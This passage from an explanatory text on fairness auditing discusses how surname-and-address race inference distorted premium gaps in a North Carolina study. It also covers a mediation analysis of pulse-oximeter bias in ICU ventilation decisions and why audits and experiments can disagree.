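Auditors who don't know customers' race often infer it. The usual method uses a person's surname to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group, then updates those probabilities using the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. A newer version also uses first names. US regulators used inferred race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether the inferences were reliable enough.

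Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested the method on 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then compared the racial gaps in monthly premiums calculated from self-reported race with those calculated from inferred race.

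| Gap compared with White voters | Self-reported race | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Black voters, controlling for age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Black voters, also controlling for local income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic voters | $3.55 | $3.32 |
| Asian voters | $2.04 | $1.77 |

Inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters by 28 to 31 per cent. It understated the gap for Hispanic voters by 6 per cent and for Asian voters by 14 per cent, though these errors almost disappeared with controls for age and sex.

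The overstatement for Black voters is surprising, because misclassifying people between two groups should make the groups look more alike. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74 per cent had described themselves as Black and 22 per cent as White. It also missed 35 per cent of the Black voters, labelling most of them White. If these errors were unrelated to premiums within each group, they would have shrunk the gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

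But the method and the insurer both use people's addresses. Suppose two areas have equal populations, one 80 per cent Black and the other 80 per cent White, and everyone in the first pays $10 more. Black residents then pay $6 more than White residents on average, because 80 per cent of Black residents and 20 per cent of White residents pay the extra $10. An auditor who mislabels a random fifth of each group will measure a gap of $3.60, while one who gives everyone the majority race of their area will mislabel the same share of each group but measure a gap of $10.

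In North Carolina, both kinds of error were present, and the second was stronger for Black voters. Xin and colleagues found larger labelling errors in zip codes whose racial make-up differed more from the state's. Even after controlling for this difference and for local income, poverty and unemployment, they found that the errors were associated with premiums. The earlier correction for randomised records would therefore not work here.

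These figures probably show the problem close to its worst, since the premiums varied only with zip code, age and sex. A lender's decisions may depend less on location, and random mislabelling could then dominate and hide part of a real gap. An auditor therefore can't assume that inferred race gives a cautious estimate. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on people's actual race and run the tests without sharing that data with the firm.

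### A measuring device as the mediator

In intensive care, a measurement can be a mediator. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin and tends to overestimate it in patients with dark skin, so a doctor may see a reassuring reading when a patient's oxygen is dangerously low. The link from attribute to feature is then partly device error, which is hard to defend as a legitimate reason to treat patients differently.

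Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, studied whether oxygen measurements led doctors to treat Black and White patients differently. They used records of 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the United States and 4,897 admissions to one hospital in Boston. They looked at whether patients received invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for them through a tube, and how long the first period of ventilation lasted.

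They adjusted for age, sex and health before admission, and sorted the later measurements into two sets of mediators. V contains the oximeter reading, the oxygen level from a blood test, and the difference between them. W contains other laboratory results and signs such as temperature. With A = 1 for Black patients and 0 for White ones, the effect through V is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, V(0, W(1)))].

The second term is the average outcome if patients were Black and had the other test results they would have as Black patients, but had the oxygen measurements of White patients with those same results. Subtracting it leaves only the effect of race on treatment through the oxygen measurements.

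| Effect through oxygen measurements | US hospitals | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ventilation | −0.21 points (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 points (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Length of ventilation | +2.3 hours (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 hours (6.9 to 7.9) |

Through this path, Black patients were very slightly less likely to receive ventilation, and those who received it stayed on it longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect on receiving ventilation may be small because doctors have enough other information to rely on when making that decision. They also found that leaving out the mediators in W, as some earlier research had done, could exaggerate the estimated effect or reverse its sign.

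The estimates don't isolate the device's error, because V includes the patient's true oxygen level. If Black patients arrived with lower oxygen than White patients with similar test results, the extra hours of ventilation could be appropriate care. Zhang and colleagues included the true level because race affects the error through both measurements, and they accept that some variables in V are not intrinsically unfair. The method also requires that V and W have no hidden common cause, but a lung disease could easily affect both.

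The confidence intervals in the table look too narrow for data of this size, especially for the Boston hospital. They come from 500 resamples, and may describe the uncertainty in the average of those resamples instead of the variation between them. The sample may also miss some of the patients whom the oximeter harmed most. It includes only patients who had a blood test soon after an oximeter reading, but a falsely reassuring reading could lead a doctor not to order the test.

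### When audits and experiments disagree

The Illinois audit was partly an experiment, because only the address varied between quotes. Xin and colleagues point out about their own premiums that using one standard driver amounts to intervening on credit, driving record and car. The differences between the Illinois quotes therefore show exactly how each insurer priced location for that driver. Changing only the driver's name would probably have made no difference to the quotes, but that result would not contradict the audit.

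Using a standard driver also hides some indirect discrimination. If Black drivers have lower credit scores on average and insurers charge more for low scores, an audit of real customers' premiums would include the resulting gap in premiums, but an audit of quotes for a teacher with excellent credit would not.

The two kinds of study conflict if both are read as measuring the same effect. Suppose an auditor finds a racial gap after controlling for every recorded feature and calls it direct discrimination, but changing the signals of race on applications never changes a decision. The auditor has probably missed an input, as Yu and colleagues appear to have done when they grouped education levels in their artificial résumés. If changing a name lowers the callback rate but an employer's records show no gap, Black applicants may have stronger qualifications that offset the penalty, or may have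 stopped applying to that employer.

Neither kind of study explains why the groups live in different places. A claimant under *Essop* doesn't need to know the reason, but anyone estimating the effect of race on premiums needs evidence about housing that an insurer's records don't contain.

An auditor with claims data can compare the gap in prices with the gap in costs to help assess whether the price gap is justified. If the insurer's records showed that drivers in minority zip codes cost $100 more a year to insure, a price gap of $158 would leave $58 unexplained. Whether the insurer may charge those drivers the extra $100 depends on which causes of higher costs the law allows it to pass on.
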